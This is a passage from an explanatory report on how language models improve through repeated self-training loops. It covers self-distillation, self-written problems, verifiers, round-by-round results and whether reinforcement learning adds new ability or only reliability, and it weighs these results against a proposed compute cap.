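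Several other groups changed the method in 2026. Zhao and colleagues never check whether the student's answer is right, while *VASPO* (2026) combines the teacher's token-by-token feedback with a verifier's reward for the same text. Other variants replace the reference solution, a change that matters more for a loop without an outside teacher. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists feedback, the model's own earlier reasoning and majority-vote answers among the alternatives. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees lessons from the agent's past attempts, and the method updates those lessons as new attempts come in. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a component to compress past experience into the form that most helps the teacher.

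### Models that write their own problems

In all the mathematics experiments so far, somebody had to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhao) removed that requirement for programming tasks. A single model proposes tasks and solves them, and Python checks the results.

Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model has to work out one of the three from the others:

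- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that would produce a given output;
- the program, given some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

Python runs each proposed program to find the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. It also checks the solver's answers, so the verifier is exact, as in the game of Go. The team supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

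To keep the tasks at a useful level, the model earns a reward for proposing them as well as for solving them. It attempts each new task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposal earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the success rate, so a task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875 and a task solved in seven earns 0.125. The tasks should therefore get harder as the model improves, as happens automatically in Go when the opponent is equally strong.

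The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pre-trained largely for programming. Its average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the loop included no mathematics problems. Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for a 14-billion model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta gained only 3.2 points, so the benefit also depends on the starting model.

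It is less clear how much new ability this represents. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.5% to 38.4% in mathematics after the same training. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, made by conventional post-training, scores 37.0% on those tests. Reaching about the same level without curated data is impressive, but the loop did not go far beyond what Alibaba could already get from the model.

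Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, combined self-written problems with self-distillation and dropped the outside verifier too. They published the method in October 2026. People supply only short topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". Each round then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a question on the topic, along with some reasoning and a candidate answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing that answer, and then solves a paraphrase. The system discards the question unless all three answers agree.
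3. The student attempts the question several times. If it always gives the candidate answer, the system discards the question as too easy.
4. The student trains on its own attempts, with feedback from a teacher that sees the candidate answer and reasoning.
5. After every update, the teacher moves 5% of the way towards the student's new weights. This lets it improve without following every fluctuation.

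The team tested Google's small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasons at length before it answers. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| E2B on MMLU, without thinking | 37.5% | 47.7% |
| E2B on MMLU, with thinking | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| E2B on GSM8K, with thinking | 72.7% | 80.9% |
| E4B on MMLU, with thinking | 76.0% | 80.1% |
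| E4B on GSM8K, with thinking | 84.4% | 93.0% |

The largest gain, 10.2 points on MMLU, came with thinking switched off. The same model already scored 69.9% with thinking on, and the loop raised that score by only 1.2 points. The loop therefore mainly taught the model to answer directly some questions that it could already reason out. This explanation fits the GSM8K improvements less well, because they appeared with thinking on.

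With thinking enabled, the method's average over four tests was higher than that of self-distillation on curated problems and solutions, by 0.2 points for E2B and 0.7 for E4B. It also beat R-Zero, another loop that writes its own problems, at both model sizes. A lack of human-written problems was not a serious obstacle, at least for these small models.

Sick and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using E2B on MMLU without thinking. Training on unfiltered questions gave 42.7%, the agreement check raised this to 45.4%, and discarding easy questions raised it to 47.7%. When the teacher saw no answer or reasoning, the score still reached 40.6%, so about 3 of the 10 points did not depend on the privileged information. Giving the teacher notes from an unrelated question did no better. On this evidence, most of the gain depends on information about the particular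 question. However, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites two studies with conflicting results, which found gains without solutions to the specific problems.

Agreement between a model's answers is a much weaker check than running a program, because a model can make the same mistake three times. The method tolerated errors fairly well. With the filters off and three-quarters of the candidate answers replaced by wrong ones, it scored 40.8%, whereas direct fine-tuning on the same material fell to 33.1%, below the starting point. But the method scored about as well with no privileged information, so the wrong answers had removed most of the benefit even if they did little damage. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

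The score peaked after seven rounds, when the model had written about 2,000 questions in total, and was slightly lower after 12 and 20. The team used seven rounds for its main results and left to future work the problem of choosing when to stop without an answer key. A model trained on three sets of topics together improved on all three but lost 4.9 points on a harder mathematics test.

### Where each round starts

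STaR and ReST-EM neither carry weights over nor train a fresh student. They return each time to the original pre-trained model.

| Method | Source of problems | Check on answers | Next round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Outside dataset | Known answers | Original weights |
| ReST-EM | Outside dataset | Known answers or program tests | Original weights |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Outside dataset | Known answers or program tests | Carried-over weights, at every update |
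| On-policy self-distillation | Outside dataset with solutions | None; the teacher sees the solution | One run with carried-over weights; the teacher keeps the original ones |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Carried-over weights |
| On-policy self-training | The model | Agreement among the model's answers | Carried-over weights for student and teacher |

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original weights each round with carrying weights over from the previous round, as ReST-EM's predecessor ReST had done. Both worked about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but the restarted model did much better on a separate programming test. Restarting kept the model from drifting too far towards one kind of task.

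The choice also affects how much training computation goes into the finished model's weights. This computation accumulates when each round continues from the previous round's weights. If each round instead restarts from the original pre-trained model, the final weights reflect only pre-training and one round of fine-tuning, however many rounds came before. Earlier rounds then influence the model only through the training data they helped produce.

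Unlike the Hex loop, which trained a fresh student, these methods all keep the pre-trained model they started with, and so they also keep its size. A language model that started from random weights would have to learn language again, which would take the full compute of pre-training.

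## How far have repeated rounds carried language models?

Most experiments that report a score for every round are short. The ones below ran for two to five rounds on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each loop trained the model for one narrow kind of task.

Two of the loops use Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prove theorems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the largest or smallest value of a function. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trained one to shorten proofs that were already correct. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a loop that works backwards from the answer, for mathematics problems that a model still failed after reinforcement learning. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared STaR and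 ReST-EM with its own method, HSIR, on medical exam questions and school mathematics. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) taught a model to turn plain requests into spreadsheet formulas.

All scores in the table are for a single attempt. For ProofOptimizer, the score is the average percentage by which the model shortens a proof. For the others, it is the share of problems solved. The changes come from unrounded scores.

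| Loop and starting model | Task | Verifier | Score at the start and after each round (%) | Change per round (points) | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptProver, from BFS-Prover-V2-7B | Optimisation theorems | Lean | 13.3 → 28.8 after two rounds | +15.5 in total, most of it in round 1 | Gains shrinking |
| ProofOptimizer, from Qwen2.5-7B | Shortening competition proofs | Lean | 17.6 → 33.4 → 45.1 → 49.0 | +15.8, +11.7, +3.9 | Still rising |
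| ProofOptimizer, from Qwen2.5-7B | Shortening university-level proofs | Lean | 3.9 → 5.2 → 6.9 → 8.2 | +1.3, +1.7, +1.3 | Still rising |
| EvoCoT, from R1-Qwen-1.5B | Six mathematics tests | Known answers | 63.6 → 64.3 → 66.7 → 65.8 | +0.7, +2.4, −0.9 | Peak after round 2 |
| EvoCoT, from Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics tests | Known answers | 51.2 → 52.2 → 53.5 → 52.9 | +1.0, +1.3, −0.6 | Peak after round 2 |
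| EvoCoT, from Llama 3.1-8B | Six mathematics tests | Known answers | 19.5 → 20.2 → 20.4 → 19.3 | +0.7, +0.2, −1.1 | Fell below its start |
| STaR, three Qwen2.5 models | Medical questions and school mathematics | Known answers | 62.5 → 64.3 → 65.1 → 64.8 | +1.9, +0.8, −0.2 | Peak after round 2 |
| ReST-EM, same models | Same | Known answers | 62.5 → 67.2 → 69.0 → 69.7 | +4.7, +1.9, +0.7 | Still rising |
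| HSIR, same models | Same | Known answers | 62.5 → 69.2 → 70.7 → 71.3 | +6.7, +1.5, +0.6 | Still rising |
| Formula SPIN, from Llama 3.1-8B | Spreadsheet formulas | Running the formula | 81.1 → 82.5 → 84.7 → 86.9 → 87.1 | +1.4, +2.2, +2.2, +0.2 | Flat after round 4 |

### Formal proof

OptProver started from a model that was good at olympiad problems but had little practice in optimisation. In each round, the model searched for proofs one step at a time, and the team trained it on the proofs that Lean accepted. The training theorems came from Lean's mathematical library, two textbooks, and about 7,000 problems that the team translated into Lean. The team tested the model on a separate set of 400 optimisation theorems.

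The original model proved 32.0% of the theorems with 32 searches per theorem, a measure called pass@32 (the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds). After two rounds, the model proved 28.8% with a single search and 50.0% with 32. The loop therefore distilled most of the benefit of 32 searches into one, and repeating the search let the new model prove many more theorems than the original had.

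Some of this gain may come from new subject matter rather than from repetition, because the training mix drew on the textbooks. But the gain did not come from copying the textbooks' proofs. When the team fine-tuned the original model directly on those proofs, it did worse on the optimisation test, apparently because their style didn't suit its way of searching. It learned much better from proofs it had found itself.

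Further rounds of expert iteration added less and less, but the loop had discarded information from the searches that could still be used. The team then trained the model to prefer steps that led to a finished proof over valid steps that led nowhere. This raised the score to 37.8% with one search and 55.3% with 32. On ProofNet, a set of general undergraduate theorems, the finished model solved 31 problems with one search, up from 21. Its 32-search score did not change on miniF2F, a set of competition problems close to what the original model was trained on.

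ProofOptimizer began with 145,000 correct proofs. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and the team kept the shortest one that Lean accepted. The team then trained the model on the cases where the new proof was at least a fifth shorter, and started the next round from the shortened proofs. Each round therefore gave the model harder exercises, because proofs are harder to shorten once the obvious padding is gone.

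On competition proofs, the third round added about a quarter as much as the first. On the much longer proofs from PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American university competition, the three rounds added similar amounts. The loop may have had a long way to go on hard material, but three small gains are not much to extrapolate from, and the model was still removing only 8% of a proof per attempt at the end.

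Gu and colleagues also tried replacing the third round with reinforcement learning. A single attempt then shortened competition proofs by 63.6%, compared with 49.0% after the ordinary third round. But the best of 32 attempts shortened them by only 70.9%, compared with 72.3%, and shortened university-level proofs by 21.1%, compared with 26.3%. Reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts better on average but more alike. This is a disadvantage for a developer who plans more rounds, because repeated sampling only helps if the samples differ.

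Amplification could still shorten proofs much further than the model had learned to. Without any further training, the team applied the finished model to its own shortened proofs eight times in a row, with 64 attempts per proof in each of the first six passes and 1,024 in the last two. Average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on the competition proofs and from 1,468 to 811 on the university-level ones.

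Reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker has taken other models to nearly gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Gu and colleagues. Because this training rewards only correctness, not readability, the proofs can be very long. Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem from 2025 is 4,357 lines long, 16 times the length of the informal version.

### Problems with known answers

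rStar-Math, described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), has the highest final score from a small model. Its loop began with 747,000 math problems and ran for four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model explored solutions by tree search, writing Python code to check each step, and a second model learned to judge the steps. By the end, the system solved 90.0% of the MATH benchmark, beating OpenAI's o1-preview, and 53.3% of AIME, a qualifying exam for the American math olympiad. These scores are for the final system with search, so they do not show how much of the gain came from each round or how much would remain without search.

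EvoCoT's gains were much smaller. Liu and colleagues took models that had already been through reinforcement learning and collected the training problems that each one failed in all eight attempts. They gave the model the right answer, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and then trained it on the problem with less and less of that reasoning as a hint. Across the six tests, two of the three models gained two or three points in two rounds and then declined.

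The drop in round three is weak evidence of a decline for the Qwen models. Two of the six tests are small, with 30 problems in AIME and 40 in AMC (another American competition), yet each counts for a sixth of the average. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose 2.3 points over the first two rounds, but six extra correct answers on these two tests alone added more than that. Over the same rounds, the model lost 1.0 point on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH, the two tests most like its training problems. Its score on the MATH training problems rose from 78.0% to 82.7%, so it had learned to solve more of the problems it practised on without getting better at new ones of the same kind.

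Llama's decline is more convincing. Its GSM8K score fell from 80.5% to 73.3% in the third round, which is unlikely to be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Liu and colleagues think the model was too weak to write good reasoning even when it could see the answer.

Zhong and colleagues provide the best comparison between methods because they gave each one the same models, questions and budget for generating solutions. Their medical questions come from MedQA, a four-option test in the style of the American licensing exam. STaR, which takes one solution per question, gained little, while ReST-EM, which takes ten, did much better. In both cases, most of the accepted solutions were to easy questions, and more than 500 of the hard ones got no correct solution, even from the 7-billion-parameter model.

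HSIR tries to get correct solutions to those questions from failed attempts. If an attempt mentioned the right answer before abandoning it, the system cuts the reasoning off there and has the model answer immediately. It also drops correct solutions whose reasoning is repetitive. In a longer test with the smallest model on MedQA, the scores for STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell within five rounds, while HSIR's kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the older methods overfitted to easy questions.

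Some of the reasoning that HSIR recovers from failed attempts is poor. For nearly 70% of the questions that the model failed in all ten attempts, HSIR could cut at least one attempt short at the correct answer, but with only four options, a rambling attempt will often mention the right letter by luck. In one of the paper's examples, the model reaches the correct option, D, only by supposing that a drug it has just found under option C might not be among the options. The model then goes back to C, but HSIR cuts the text at D and counts it as a correct solution. Scores still improved, so the benefit of including hard questions apparently outweighed the harm from such reasoning.

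A model can also get worse at other tasks while its score on the training task holds steady. Zhong and colleagues tested IRPO, a loop that trains a model to favour its correct solutions over its incorrect ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics for three rounds, its mathematics score stayed between 91% and 92%, but its MedQA score fell from 52.6% to 41.3%. A version of HSIR that used the same kind of training held steady on MedQA at about 53.5%. When this version trained on medical questions instead, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 28.8% after the first round to 34.6% after the third. Guessing would give 25%, so the model remained weak at science, but some of the skill transferred.

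### Spreadsheet formulas, and the step to agents

Formula SPIN verifies the model's formula by running it on the table and comparing the result with that of a reference formula from the dataset. This check is exact and takes very little compute. Training then makes the reference formula more likely relative to the model's own. A formula that gives a wrong result counts fully against the model, while one that is written differently from the reference but gives the right result counts only a little.

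SPIN, an earlier method, treats every formula that differs from the reference as wrong, so it may penalise A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 in one example and SUM(A1:A5) in another, although they are equivalent. The model got worse after the first round with SPIN, but improved for four rounds with the execution check. With the check, it also did better on a second collection of spreadsheets, where its share of correct results rose from 71.7% to 78.5%.

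The fourth round added almost nothing, but Xie had also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, to a fifth of its earlier value for that round. As with AlphaGo Zero, it is hard to tell whether the schedule caused the plateau. Scores on the second collection also stayed flat in later rounds, which makes a real plateau more likely. The loop stalled even though amplification still offered a large gain to distil. When the finished model wrote ten formulas per request and the system chose the most common result, accuracy on a sample of 128 requests rose from 86.7% to 93.8%.

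Formula SPIN is only partly a self-distillation loop, because every round trains the model toward the reference formulas and away from its own output. In theory, the process ends when the model's formulas are indistinguishable from those in the dataset, so the model cannot be expected to improve far beyond that point.

Writing a spreadsheet formula is also very different from repairing a software project or operating other programs, as an agent does. An agent takes many steps that depend on one another, and a test at the end does not show which step went wrong. None of the loops in the table trains for work like that, so they provide little evidence about how quickly such skills would improve or level off.

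### How much came from a stronger model?

Many self-improvement experiments begin with data from a larger model. In the HSIR study, each model first learned to reason at length from 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 (500 for some smaller datasets). Those solutions stayed in the training data for every round of fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues tested how much the solutions' source mattered by changing it and training a 3-billion-parameter model for one round of HSIR on MedQA.

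| Source of the initial solutions | Before the loop | After one round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0% | 55.7% | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model | 50.0% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 42.5% | 48.0% | 5.5 |
| The model itself | 48.7% | 50.2% | 1.5 |

With self-written solutions instead of DeepSeek-R1's, the model started from almost the same score, but the loop gained less than a quarter as much. The gain was about 19 more correct answers out of 1,273, which could be chance. Even this version had some outside help, because the model saw three examples from DeepSeek-R1 before writing its solutions. For this model and test, most of the improvement that seemed to come from the loop depended on a small amount of good reasoning from another model.

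Other results in the study show that the loop also contributes. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned models on all of DeepSeek-R1's several thousand solutions, then ran one round of HSIR, which added 4.3 points on MedQA for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model. After three rounds of HSIR, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on school mathematics than a version trained on the full set of DeepSeek-R1 solutions without the loop (91.4% to 87.8%), but lower on medical questions (68.7% to 74.0%). A plausible reason is that medical questions depend more on facts, which a model cannot get by sampling its own answers.

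The known answers mattered less, at least in the first round. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote among the model's own answers, one round of HSIR raised the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 6.7 using the known answers. They did not run this version for more rounds, where mistakes in the votes could build up.

The other experiments used outside models in different ways. In ProofOptimizer, a 32-billion-parameter prover wrote the original proofs, but the model being trained had to find the shorter versions itself. The smallest EvoCoT model had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before the experiment started, which explains much of its high starting score. It then gained three points over two rounds using only its own reasoning and the known answers.

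### Long climbs and short ones

The number of rounds is a poor measure of how far a loop has gone. The self-training loop of Sick and colleagues peaked after seven rounds that used about 2,000 questions in total, while a single round of ProofOptimizer worked through 145,000 proofs. EvoCoT's two useful rounds also came after reinforcement learning, itself a loop with very small steps, had already raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.3% to 51.2% on the same six tests.

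The size of a round in FLOP is more relevant to a cap, and these rounds were small. For the largest model in the HSIR study, the MedQA loop drew ten solutions of up to 2,048 tokens for each of about 8,300 questions, then trained on the accepted ones three times. If every solution had reached the token limit and passed the check, ordinary sampling and training would have taken about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per round. That is about 1/400 of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft and 1/4,000 of the level at which the draft bans large post-training runs. Plateaus at this scale do not show where a loop close to the cap would level off.

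The largest gains in the table came from tasks on which the starting model did poorly but sometimes succeeded. OptProver and ProofOptimizer started at 13% and 18%, and their verifiers could detect every success. But an exact verifier is evidently not enough to sustain gains over many rounds, since OptProver's gains shrank after the first round and Formula SPIN's nearly vanished in the fourth.

Having problems that stay difficult also seems to matter. AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving for hundreds of iterations, got such problems from self-play. ProofOptimizer did this to a lesser degree by feeding its shortened proofs into the next round. STaR and ReST-EM reused the same questions each round and collected mostly solutions to the easy ones. The HSIR comparison gives the most direct evidence because it kept the models and questions fixed, and the method that recovered more solutions to hard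 questions was the one still improving after five rounds. However, HSIR also filtered out repetitive solutions, and the five-round test used a single small model, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the longer improvement came from the harder questions alone.

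## What sets the ceiling on a self-training loop?

A self-training loop stops improving when it runs out of useful training examples. This can happen because the model never finds a correct answer to the problems it still fails, or because the verifier accepts too many wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether these loops add new abilities or only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

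### Finding a correct answer

A self-training loop that relies on sampling can only learn from answers the model has a realistic chance of producing. Researchers call the probability a model gives to correct answers its coverage. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to find its first correct answer. That is five attempts at p = 0.2 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001. In the second case, a developer who stops after 100 attempts has only about a 1% chance of finding a correct answer.

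Poor coverage limits the loop partly because solutions take more compute to find. The 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per attempt. Finding one solution to each of a million problems would take 10²¹ FLOP at p = 0.2. At p = 0.0001, it would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap in MIRI's draft. Training on the million solutions takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP either way.

A few very hard problems can account for most of the sampling. If 99 problems have a success probability per attempt of p = 0.2 and one has p = 0.0001, the average number of attempts needed per problem is 105, compared with 5 without the hard one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use this average of 1/p as their measure of coverage. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers from a fixed model and reads their probabilities needs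 a number of samples at least proportional to this average. In their proof, p is the probability of the answer the model itself rates highest, but the same arithmetic applies to correct answers that a verifier picks out. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples, though the proof of this requires extra assumptions about the model.

A low p can also rise as the loop runs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a solution. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, a 40-step solution succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 90%, the solution succeeds about once in 68 attempts, often enough for ordinary sampling to find it.

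This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that the skills carry over from easier problems, and that the model can already do every step some of the time. If one step needs an idea the model never produces, improving the other 39 will not help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that this kind of reinforcement learning cannot make progress if the starting model never generates a correct answer.

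### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

| Success rate p | Right answers accepted per 10,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted per 10,000 attempts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
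| 0.0001 | About 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows. Filtering fails first on the hardest problems because almost all the attempts are wrong, so even the small share that the verifier wrongly accepts outnumbers the right answers. To reach 69% at p = 0.01, the verifier would have to accept only 0.4% of wrong answers instead of 10%. An exact verifier such as Lean avoids this problem, but a model that judges its own answers does not.

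Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a verifier can contribute to a round of training. Let J(f) be the average score of model f on a set of problems, and let f[w] stand for the same model's answers after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f).

In the example above, the gap is 49 percentage points at p = 0.2 and 7 points at p = 0.01. If the next generation learned to reproduce the accepted answers perfectly, its score would rise by the size of the gap.

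Song and colleagues measured the gap for models of up to 72 billion parameters that judged their own answers. The smallest models had almost no positive gap on mathematics, even though they solved some problems. With some judging methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute. A lineage of models trained under a compute cap would therefore be at a disadvantage if it had to grade its own work.

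The task also matters. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that cannot answer a trivia question usually cannot identify the right answer either. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers, even though a finished grid is easy to check against the rules. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2-72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but did nothing useful for the 7-billion-parameter version. A short program could check the same grids perfectly, so a developer can sometimes remove this limit without improving the model.

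Combining several checks also helps. A second check with the same error rates as the one in the table, but independent mistakes, would raise the share of right answers at p = 0.01 from 8% to 45%. In practice the benefit was smaller. When Song and colleagues kept only the Qwen2-72B answers that passed three kinds of self-check, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

Repeating the loop on school mathematics shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The first rounds probably remove the mistakes the model can recognise, leaving wrong answers that it accepts, so judging them again changes little. The number of rounds may not apply to newer models, because these experiments limited answers to 512 tokens and used only one judgement per answer, while reasoning models can spend far longer checking their work.

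### Sharpening what the model already knows

Huang and colleagues explain why self-judging can help even when nothing enters the loop from outside. They describe this as sharpening, which means training a model to give more probability to the answers it already rates highly. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a finished answer, but finding the most probable answer can take an enormous search.

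A model that writes two-token answers might start with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses among three equally likely second tokens, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B, it chooses the same second token 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to an answer that starts with A, which misses the most likely answer. Sampling several answers and keeping the most probable one will usually find it, and training on that answer makes the model more likely to produce it again.

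Huang and colleagues tested the sampling step on seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers per question. Choosing the most probable of these answers often scored better than picking the most likely token at each step. They also trained some of the models on the chosen answers, and those models kept a significant part of the improvement.

Sharpening ends once the model reliably gives the answer it rates most likely. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more confident in it. Checking samples against known answers or program tests can correct such mistakes because it adds information the model lacks, but only if the right answer appears among the samples.

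### Does training add ability or only reliability?

Even with a perfect verifier, a loop may only teach a model to solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models generally caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

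In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Test problems, one attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the trained model was almost three times as likely to solve a test problem on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solved about 43 more of the 821 problems than the trained model did. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME exam, the original model could solve 23 with repeated sampling. A trained version could solve 19, all of which the original could also solve.

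For comparison, Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion of ability when a model learns from a better teacher, which strengthens the evidence that reinforcement learning did not produce one.

The narrowing did not always occur when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same mathematics problems. With 256 attempts, three matched or slightly beat the starting model on the competition test, and all six slightly beat it on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. These differences are small, but they suggest that the loss of coverage depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

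Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder to explore than Go because the number of possible texts is so vast. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves and still finish games, but a language model needs pre-training to write anything sensible. Random departures from what it has learned usually produce nonsense, so the model finds most of its rewards close to what it could already write.

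### What pass@k can and cannot show

In a self-training loop, pass@k measures how many problems can provide training data for the next round. If a developer can run 256 attempts per problem, pass@256 is the share of problems that will produce at least one correct solution to train on. When pass@256 falls, the next generation has fewer problems to learn from, even if the model's average accuracy has risen.

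The measure is a less reliable test of whether a model has an ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME, so lucky guesses explain only a small part of its coverage on those problems.

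Failing to find a correct answer doesn't show that the model has zero probability of producing one. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of being correct, all 256 attempts will fail 77% of the time. A problem can therefore move from unsolved to solved by chance when researchers repeat the test.

Pass@k also does not measure whether anyone could use the ability. A model that finds a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is correct. If training raises the success rate to one in two, the model becomes much more useful to that person, but pass@10,000 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. A compute cap is meant to prevent dangerous uses, so a large gain in reliability could matter even if the loop never solves a problem outside the original model's coverage.

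### The replies

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can make real gains even as its pass@256 falls. Pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k independent attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of solving it in one attempt. If a model succeeds in one of eight training attempts, p is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike and so reduce its chance of solving other problems.

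They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pre-trained for mathematics. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had originally solved. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's score. This suggests that the narrowing comes partly from training mostly on problems the model can already solve.

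ProRL, a 2025 project, took a different approach and ran reinforcement learning for much longer. Its developers reported that this increased the number of problems a model could solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined ProRL v2 and 19 other released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each one with the model it started from. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and Yang divided the change in its score into three parts:

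- finishing, or completing an answer before the token limit;
- reliability, or getting more of the completed answers right;
- reach, or solving problems for which the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus any problems lost in the same way.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets. For ProRL v2, the whole gain on physics at the 8,000-token limit used in training came from finishing answers within that limit. Across the released models, giving the starting models more tokens closed most of the finishing gap. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model in a pair had solved, and only 3.5% of these wins held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions.

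Reach subtracts losses from gains, so it could hide new abilities in the way Chen and colleagues describe. The check of individual physics problems makes this less likely, because few of the apparent gains turned out to be real. However, all 20 trained models started from models already good at long reasoning, and most had little or no physics in their reinforcement learning data. The study is therefore weaker evidence about what a loop could do with problems chosen to extend a model's abilities.

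Together, these experiments suggest that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable and only occasionally enables them to solve new problems. The survey on reward modelling reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that new behaviour may appear on problems near the limit of a model's ability. A loop that kept choosing problems near that limit as the model improved might therefore make more progress than one that trained on a fixed set.

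### Climbing from easy problems to hard ones

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of such a climb in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with only 14 million parameters. Each model first learned from correct answers to easy problems. In each later round, it answered slightly harder problems, and its answers became training data for the next round.

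| Task | Hardest problems in the initial training | Level reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with digits in reverse order | 16 digits | 100 digits, almost perfectly | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits, with over 98% accuracy | Remove unusually short answers |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits, almost perfectly | Remove short answers and require agreement between four of five models |
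| Shortest paths through mazes | 9 moves | 30 moves | Require agreement among three models |

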